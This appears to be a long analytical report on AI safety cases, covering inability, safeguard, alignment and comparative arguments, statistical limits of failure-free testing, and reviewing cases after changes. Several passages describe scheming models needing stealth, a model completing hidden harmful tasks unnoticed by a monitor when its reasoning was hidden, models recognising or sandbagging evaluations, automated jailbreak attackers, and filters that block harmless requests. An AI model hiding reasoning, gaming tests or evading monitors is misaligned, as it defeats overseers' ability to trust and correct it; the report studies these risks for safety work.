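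Google DeepMind applied an inability argument to a broader danger, a model that schemes against the company using it. Phuong and colleagues presented the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure.

The top claim in Google DeepMind's safety case is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Google DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that the model has no unintended goals.

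The first branch says what a scheming model would need. One requirement is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled people. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge. The second branch says that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other. If *H* stands for severe harm, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A* for sufficient awareness, the argument is:

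- *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
- The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
- Therefore the model can't cause *H*.

Google DeepMind supports the first branch by citing research on awareness as expert consensus. It supports the stealth requirement by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The required level of stealth therefore depends on how closely people watch the model, so the case doesn't rest purely on inability.

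The second branch rests on sixteen tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind compared the model's results on the stealth tests with people's, and set a pass rate for the awareness tests. For both sets, it also had to claim that the tasks reflect the real ability, since failure on an irrelevant task would not be evidence that the model lacks it.

An argument joined by "or" is attractive to a team with little time, because showing that one ability is missing would be enough. The second set of tests is a strong backup only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, if each set had a 10 per cent chance of missing a real ability, both would miss only 1 per cent of the time. But Google DeepMind listed the same defeater for both halves of the argument, which is that a model might hide its abilities or testers might fail to bring them out. If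 one such fault spoiled both sets of tests, the chance of missing both abilities could be close to 10 per cent.

Google DeepMind also published the tests, so a team can run them on a later model without building its own. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the safety case from outside, thought the results only weakly supported the case's claims about real deployment.

### Arguing from safeguards

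Once a model has a dangerous skill, the developer can argue that nobody will be able to use it. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developer describes the restrictions, assumes that some users or models will try their best strategy for causing a catastrophe, has a red team look for those strategies, and shows that they fail.

Anthropic made an argument of this kind for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had concluded that the underlying model exceeded the company's safety thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It offered the model to selected partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, with filters that screen requests on dangerous topics.

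To test the cyber filters, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 with its safety training removed. The attacker tried to get the tested model to do hacking tasks, and could split a task into small steps over up to 400 turns. It completed most of the tasks against Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5 per cent against Fable 5.

10a Labs, an outside tester, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about five days on a published technique without finding a jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards) that worked on every kind of request. It did find a method that let the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, and needed another five days to adapt it to the filters used at launch. The testers mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar filters. Testing safeguards on an older model saves time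 because the work can start before the new model is finished. Once it is finished, the developer still has to check that the filters work as well on it.

These tests show how the filters hold up against a skilled team for a few days. After release, thousands of people can attack them for months and share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues warn about this difference in effort, so the author has to explain how the company will detect a successful attack and repair the filter. Some safeguards also depend on a property of the model that could change. Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, it almost always caught Opus 5.5. On one test with the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time. A safety case built on this monitor would fail if a later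 model stopped writing down its reasoning, or if the writing no longer matched what the model did.

Building safeguards takes much longer than attacking them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing its stricter protections before any of its models required them. A developer that waits until a test reveals a dangerous skill will probably have to delay the release or argue from safeguards it has barely tested.

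### Arguing that the model is aligned

An alignment argument would make many safeguards less important, but it is the hardest to finish. Clymer and colleagues say the safety case author must first show that the model behaves well across a wide variety of reliable tests, then show that it will continue to do so in use. Very rare inputs that no test included might trigger terrible behaviour. The model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. To deal with this, the safety case author could show that the model isn't pretending, or find out whether it internally represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both approaches to need fundamental research advances.

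Anthropic's reports on sabotage come close to an alignment argument. In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and puts the risk at "very low but not negligible". The report also describes monitoring and the security of the model's parameters, so the argument doesn't depend only on the model behaving well. But Anthropic published the report after releasing the model in February 2026, so outsiders could not read the argument before the release, though the company's leaders may have known it.

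New evidence can also weaken an alignment argument after the decision. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it assessed the model's alignment risk as very low. In August it raised its general estimate to low because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. The change came from what people learned about models already in use, so a team can't prevent such revisions by testing the new model for longer, but it can say in the safety case what kind of incident would make it reconsider the decision.

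### Comparing a model with earlier ones

Comparing a new model with one the developer has already tested is often sound when the new model is weaker. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 fell below its higher thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 fell below them too. In October 2026, the company ran only automated tests of whether the small model Haiku 5.5 could help with known weapons. It skipped the tests with human experts and participants, which are usually the slowest.

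This reasoning is valid only if the new model is weaker at the skills that matter. Haiku 5.5 did better than the much larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting properties of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and an average score would have hidden this exception. Anthropic then found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. The length of a test matters too, because a short test can make two models look more alike than they are. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, noted that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on two tests of exploiting software flaws when each had two hours, but fell behind when they had six.

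A developer may also compare its model with those already on the market, and argue that if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects almost nobody. That is reasonable for a single release, provided the older model really is available to the same people. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 concludes that the model's chemical and biological risk doesn't exceed that of Mythos 5. Because only selected partners could use Mythos 5, that comparison alone couldn't show that Opus 5 added little to what the public already had. Anthropic didn't rely on it alone, and kept the protections it had used for Opus 4.8. With the earlier Opus 4.7, it had acknowledged that general access creates ways to cause harm that a restricted release does not.

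Repeating the argument can let the total risk rise without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose each model may be up to a fraction *d* riskier than the one before, and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of the first. After *n* releases, the risk can be as high as:

*r*<sub>*n*</sub> = *r*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *d* is 10 per cent and the company releases six models a year, the risk can roughly triple in two years, because 1.1<sup>12</sup> is about 3.1. Every comparison may be made honestly, but a 10 per cent increase may be too small for the tests to detect, so no single comparison would reveal the trend. Competition makes this worse when two companies take turns justifying releases by comparison with each other's latest model. The total risk can grow even if no new model is more capable than the last, because a cheaper model may attract more users or run many more tasks.

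Anthropic has reported some movement of this kind. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) bases its overall conclusion on the model not going beyond the company's most capable one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argued that capabilities are improving faster than alignment, so the true risk keeps rising while people take the absence of a disaster as reassurance. The system cards don't prove him right, since they contain judgements of risk rather than measurements. But if a label such as "very low" covers a wide range, the risk can rise repeatedly without the label changing.

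Comparing each model with a fixed limit prevents the drift. Anthropic's argument about Sonnet 5.5 does this by using Opus 5.5 to relate the model to a fixed threshold. A developer comparing its model with the market could keep one well-studied older model as the reference for a year and add up the permitted increases. This takes little extra work, but it will eventually force the developer to make one of the slower arguments.

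### Applying stricter safeguards when in doubt

Precautionary classification means treating a model as if it had a dangerous capability because the developer can't rule it out. The developer applies the stricter safeguards at once instead of waiting to settle the question. Anthropic has done this since 2025. Its AI Safety Level 3 includes stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters. The company later defined a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it could substantially help someone with only basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon of a known type.

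| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Not sure whether it had crossed the threshold for Level 3 | Level 3; the weaker Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Could not clearly rule out the risks that require Level 3, but did rule out the need for Level 4 | Level 3, as a provisional precaution |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | Ruled out the need for Level 3 | Level 2 |
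| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Probably below the next threshold for AI research, though most automated tests no longer showed it | Level 3, plus a promised sabotage report to meet that threshold's requirements early |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Hard to say with full confidence whether any model had crossed CB-1 | Treated as CB-1, with filters working in real time |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | As capable as models already treated as CB-1, but below the threshold for novel weapons | Treated as CB-1, with wider limits on biology research |

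Anthropic didn't apply the stricter level automatically, and used the lower one for Haiku 4.5 when its tests gave a clear answer. The policy behind these decisions has since changed. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, reports that the version adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

A developer can save time by taking precautions before it knows whether the capability is real. Showing whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help would probably take a trial lasting months. The developer can instead act on a few days of tests that fail to rule the capability out. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Fable 5, making the filters broad and hard to evade so that it could launch the model sooner. It accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests from legitimate users.

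The classification doesn't show that the stricter safeguards are strong enough. The developer has replaced an inability argument with a safeguards argument, which it still has to finish. For Opus 5, Anthropic described the remaining risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible".

Applying safeguards as a precaution also does not show how far past the threshold a model has gone. Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 both got Level 3 protections, although Anthropic released them 16 months apart and the second is far more capable. The developer therefore has to keep testing for the next threshold, where the same doubt arises. Anthropic warned in November 2025 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show clearly that a model was below the next threshold for weapons. At that point, a developer can apply stricter safeguards as a precaution only if it has already built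 them. Otherwise it has to restrict the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or wait.

Engineers in older industries use a similar method when they design for the worst plausible conditions instead of measuring the real ones exactly. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed and how well a driver could control it. The combined rating determines how rigorous the safety work must be. An engineer who isn't sure whether drivers could control a fault can assume that they couldn't and do the stricter work. Boeing instead assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react in time.

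The closest comparison is a safety margin, but AI developers can't calculate theirs. The imaginary pressure cooker held at 6 bar and never exceeded 2 bar in use, so its margin was a factor of three. The maker could calculate that because the vessel's strength and the load on it are both pressures. A model's skill and a filter's strength have no common unit. A developer that moves up one level of protection knows it has added some margin, but can't say whether the safeguards are now three times as strong as they need to be or still too weak.

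## What a short testing period can and cannot show

An AI developer can't calculate a safety margin the way a pressure cooker manufacturer can, but it can run its system many times and count the failures. A test with no failures shows less than people tend to assume, and simple arithmetic gives the limit on what can be concluded from it.

### The limit from failure-free testing

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester doesn't know *p*, but can work out how high it would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

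- (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
- *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all *n* trials. If a system does pass them all, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. The rate may be far lower, but passing every trial doesn't show how much lower.

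| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

An AI system that passes ten thousand trials without a failure could still fail 3,000 times a day in a popular product. That many failures may be acceptable if they are rude answers, but disastrous if they give useful help with a weapon.

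The number of trials a team can run depends on how long each one takes. With 100 copies of a model running for ten days, a team could complete 1.44 million one-minute conversations, but only 2,400 tasks of ten hours each. Even if all 2,400 went well, the failure rate could be 1 in 800. As models take on longer tasks, the same testing period therefore shows less about how often they fail.

Aviation has a much stricter requirement. Regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from a critical system, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft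 flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating Buhl and colleagues' limit for AI, one in ten million per year, would take 30 million years without a failure.

Short tests are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a model misbehaves once in every 100 uses, 300 trials have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. A single success at a dangerous task also refutes the claim that the model can't do it, if the testers can rule out luck or a leaked answer.

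### Why more testing did not solve the problem

Two papers from 1993 explained why engineers could not close this gap with more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a computer that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. With ten copies, about as many as most budgets allow, they would wait 114,000 years.

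Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could repair each fault as they found it and predict the reliability of the final version from the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

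As testing continues, reliability improves more slowly because the most troublesome faults appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers gain confidence in a repair only by running the repaired program for a long time.

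Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in another way. An observer who has watched a system run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it this chance of surviving another *t* hours:

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the chance is one half. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed 10,000 trials without a failure has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 uses without one. At ten million uses a day, 10,000 uses take about 86 seconds.

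A short testing period can be enough when a system rarely receives inputs in service but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days of testing would be enough even for their aviation requirement if a system received one input a month in service and engineers could test ten a second. This exception seems to favour AI, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and some dangerous situations are rare in use. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was acceptable, which may take longer than producing it.

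Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate very large numbers of tests, so the main doubts had moved to the software that runs the tests and the method that judges the results. If an automatic grader detects only half of a model's failures, the limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials doubles to about 6/*n*. If it can't detect one kind of failure at all, the trials put no limit on that kind, however many are run.

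They also corrected readers who took their work to set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

### What conventional engineering adds

Airliners carry passengers despite these calculations, so their makers must have other grounds for confidence. One is that engineers base the design on theories that have worked before, keep it simple and make parts stronger than necessary. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that designers of critical computers should choose a structure that engineers can check, for example by limiting how many components interact.

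Testing under severe conditions helps less with software than with steel structures. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 20, so a few severe tests cover many mild conditions. A program can handle a difficult input and then fail on one that looks easier, because there is no single quantity, like the load on a bridge, that makes failure more likely as it increases. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program has a property, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

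Redundancy can also add confidence, but less than it would if failures were independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. An AI company that uses one language model to check another should expect the same problem.

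Redundancy works better when the backup is a simple, separate mechanism. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add other protection.

Prior operation also helps, but past success is weaker evidence than it seems. If a design method has produced a sufficiently reliable system *n* times out of *n*, and an engineer starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent, far below the near-certainty a critical system requires. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Makers of physical products can change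 a design a little at a time and keep each version in service long enough to build up a record, whereas a frontier model often has a successor before it has much of one.

Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the combination still fell short of the strictest requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Standards bodies have accepted some of these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. The airliner guideline gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its authors could not trust the figures from any available method.

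Littlewood and Strigini objected to requiring an extremely low failure rate and then approving the software on evidence that can't demonstrate it. They preferred either to set a less demanding requirement openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, or not to use the system. An AI developer has the same options. It can say that 10,000 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 uses and argue that the benefits justify that risk, which is more honest than calling the model safe.

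### How conservative Bayesian methods use earlier evidence

Engineers often have good reasons to trust a system before they test it, but the 3/*n* calculation ignores them. Bayesian statistics can include these reasons. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results. Justifying a probability for every possible rate is difficult, and when a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

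*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of conservative Bayesian inference that needs only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 90 per cent confidence that the designers have met their target. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

When there are no failures, the least favourable case is easy to describe. Either the system only just meets the designers' target rate *ε*, or its rate is only just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to claim. A system just above the limit is the hardest kind of unacceptable system to detect, because it would pass the most tests. If *θ* is the assessor's earlier confidence that the system meets its target, the number of clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

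*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a car whose makers want to show that it causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. Its design target is a hundredth of the human rate. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design target needs 69 million, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

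The same formula applies to the AI example. Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 and has a design target a hundred times lower. If it was 90 per cent confident before testing that the system met the design target, it needs about 2,500 clean trials instead of 10,000. If it was only 10 per cent confident, it needs about 17,300.

Confidence justifies less testing only to the extent that there are good reasons for it. A driverless car may have a simple backup that stops it safely, and engineers can check this backup by ordinary methods. An AI developer might have comparable evidence that a model in training has no route to the internet, but it has no evidence that strong about how the model will behave. The formula also gives the same result whether or not the confidence is justified. At *θ* = 0.95 it requires no tests, so the officials who assumed that the Nimrod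 was "safe anyway" could have satisfied it with that assumption alone.

Dependence between trials is another problem. Suppose a developer produces 10,000 test requests by rewording 100 basic ones, and the model treats every version of a request alike. The developer then has the equivalent of 100 trials, and the failure rate could be 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by letting the assessor state how likely the results are to depend on one another.

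The method can also help a company decide how quickly to expand use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and expands as safe operation supports stronger claims. After 10,000 clean trials, a company that allowed 1,000 uses a day could expect at most about one failure every three days. Ten days with no detected failures would double its evidence. This works only if monitoring would notice a failure and early users behave like later ones.

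### Why clean trials count for less with AI

The calculations so far assume that the trials resemble later use. That assumption fails for attackers because they choose their requests. Suppose one request in a billion gets past a model's filters. Ten thousand random trials would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. But an attacker who finds such a request can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate then depends on how many people copy the attack, which we can't predict from random trials.

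Anthropic acted on a similar concern in September 2026. Although it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5, it temporarily widened the safety margin in its filters because of the model's capabilities. In tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards used in the public product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Much of the protection therefore came from the safeguards, which attackers will try to get around.

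If a model recognises tests, its behaviour in them may not show how it behaves in use. If it recognised 90 per cent of 10,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 1,000 would be informative, and the limit would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The developer can't make this correction reliably, because it doesn't know how many tests the model recognised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

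Repeating a capability test doesn't help if the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance, because every trial has the same fault. According to system card extracts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expert teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise in 2026 reported significant operational problems. These did not necessarily come from the model, and some came from the products and tools around it. Someone with better tools might have got more out of the same model.

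Tests can also become too easy. If a model answers all 100 questions in a benchmark correctly, the tester can say that it would get fewer than about 3 per cent of similar questions wrong, but learns nothing about harder ones. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill stopped being useful for this reason with Opus 4.6. In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that the best models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Testers can no longer use such scores to show that a model lacks the knowledge, but the scores also don't show that a beginner could use that knowledge.

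### Strong evidence arrives late

Hong and colleagues investigated that question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

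The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome in advance.

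Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

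So few people finished that the trial was too small to establish whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation suggests that a 90 per cent chance of detecting it would have required more than 400 people in each group. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on these participants, but a safety case can't cite it as proof that the models gave no help.

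The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. A determined attacker might have more skill or find better tools, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

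The trial started in late June 2025, and the paper appeared nearly eight months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the sessions ended, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results were public. The trial therefore could not have informed the release of the models it tested, but it remains useful as a check on cheaper tests because it showed how poorly a benchmark score can predict success in a laboratory.

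Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after Opus 5.5. As with Mythos 5, the public version has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes a model at that level as able to stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

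Mowshowitz's review quotes some of the evidence. Participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one involving rare-earth elements and the other viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The same estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report from any model tested so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 still made subtle mistakes of judgement throughout, and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

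Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a sudden jump in their capabilities. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt seems justified, especially about jumps that happen after release. In the exercise, the model saved experts a great deal of time but lacked good judgement. If a new tool or technique supplied that judgement, the rest of the model's ability might become useful all at once. Anthropic would probably notice a jump that came with a new model, provided the teams in its exercise could elicit it. It is much less likely to predict one that outsiders discover later. The gradual improvement from one model to the next offers little reassurance, because nobody has shown that it must stay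 gradual.

### Using scarce test time

Testers can gain time by starting on an early checkpoint. METR (2026) used an early checkpoint of Mythos 5.2 and wrote its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That gave Anthropic several weeks to respond.

Failure-free test results from an early checkpoint don't count fully towards a claim about the final model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to be run on the version of the software that the claim covers. The early weeks are therefore better for work that doesn't depend on a failure-free record, such as finding broken tests, discovering which attacks succeed and replacing tasks that have become too easy. The team can reserve a fixed number of trials for the final version and run them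 in the last few days.

A reusable set of tests saves the work of building new ones and makes models easier to compare. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 for biological risk, it could see that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had previously ruled out CB-2. Repeated use also gives engineers more chances to find mistakes in the tests and the grader. But old tests become too easy, and their answers may end up in training data. A developer can limit these problems by keeping some tests secret and adding new ones for each model, though it then has to maintain both sets.

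Stopping rules take almost no effort, and they prevent a mistake that is tempting near a deadline. Suppose a team needs 10,000 clean trials to support its claim, and each time the model fails, the team makes a small fix and restarts the count. If the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000 and the fixes do nothing, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. The chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. A safety case that reports only the last run makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

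Butler and Finelli described the usual remedy, which is to choose before testing how many failures will end the test and how many copies to run, based on the acceptable chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. A developer could decide to run about 15,800 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same claim as 10,000 trials with no failures. It would write down in advance what counts as a failure, and report every attempt.

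For capability tests, the rule should also cover how hard the team will try to bring out the model's best performance. The team might continue until three successive attempts to improve the model's instructions and tools have failed to raise its score, or until it has used a fixed budget. If the budget runs out while scores are still rising, the team shouldn't claim to have found the model's limit. Anthropic could similarly answer Mowshowitz's request by stating before its next biology exercise which feasibility score would put a model over the CB-2 threshold.

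## Keeping a safety case valid when the model changes

A model's safety case can become invalid even if its parameters stay the same, because the case also depends on the model's tools, its users and what testers know about it. Any of these can change within days of approval. By contrast, the seal on a pressure cooker hardens with age, so the maker can print a replacement date in the manual. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the field's open research questions. Two large developers and the European Union have since written rules on it.

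### How a safety case expires

New training is the most obvious reason a safety case stops being valid. After another RL run, the old test results are from a model the company no longer uses, and nobody yet knows which skills the run added.

New tools and new users can have a similar effect even if the model isn't retrained. A model that could only write code becomes more capable when it can also run the code, search the web or spend longer on each problem. Opening a model to the public adds hostile users, whom a safety case for selected partners could leave out. A customer may also build the model into a product that the developer never tested.

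Sometimes the model stays the same but people learn more about it. Someone publishes a jailbreak, or finds instructions that get much better work out of the model than the testers got. The model was just as dangerous when the company approved it, but the safety case understated the danger.

A safety case can also contain an assumption that was false from the start. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing the filters more thoroughly would not have revealed the gap, because they weren't running on those conversations.

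### How to review a change

A change review finds out which parts of the old safety case still hold, so that the team doesn't have to redo all of it. Suppose a company wants to give its coding assistant a web browser. The team starts by listing the assumptions in the existing case, then marks the ones a browser could affect:

| Assumption in the old case | Could a browser affect it? | What the team does |
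|---|---|---|
| The model is worse than an apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, it can look up published attacks | Reruns the hacking tasks with the browser |
| The filter checks every instruction the model receives | Yes, a web page can contain instructions | Extends the filter to web pages and asks a red team to attack it |
| The model can't send customers' code to outsiders | Yes, a browser can upload files | Blocks uploads and tests the block |
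| The monitor can follow the model's written reasoning | Probably not | Runs a small sample of new tests, then carries the old result over |
| Outsiders can't copy the model's parameters | No, the browser runs on separate servers | Asks an engineer to confirm the separation, then carries the argument over |
| Staff can suspend an account within an hour | No | Carries the old result over |

The third step is to gather new evidence for the affected assumptions. The last is to record which evidence the team carried over, which version of the system it came from, why it still applies and who decided to keep it.

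The second step is the easiest to get wrong. People who want a change to go ahead have a reason to mark few assumptions as affected, and even a careful engineer can miss a connection. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it did not reopen the safety analysis of the weaker version. A colleague from outside the project could challenge every "no" by looking for a way the change would make the assumption false. The team can also rerun a random sample of the evidence it thinks is unaffected. If the results differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain, the team has missed something and should widen the review.

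Reviewers should compare the new version with the last fully assessed one. Comparing it only with the previous version would allow gradual drift, as a chain of comparative arguments does.

A review saves much less work after new training than after adding the browser. The browser leaves three of the six assumptions mostly intact, but an RL run could affect any claim about how the model behaves, so only the last two assumptions, about the servers and the staff, would carry over without new tests.

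### Three methods from older industries

A small change to an aircraft can be expensive to approve if engineers have to reopen the whole safety case. British defence companies and researchers at the University of York tried to make the cost depend on the size of the change by dividing the case into modules. One module might cover the engine controls and another the cockpit displays. Each module has an interface that lists its guarantees to the other modules and its assumptions about them. If engineers replace the display software without changing that module's guarantees or assumptions, they don't have to revise the argument about the engine controls.

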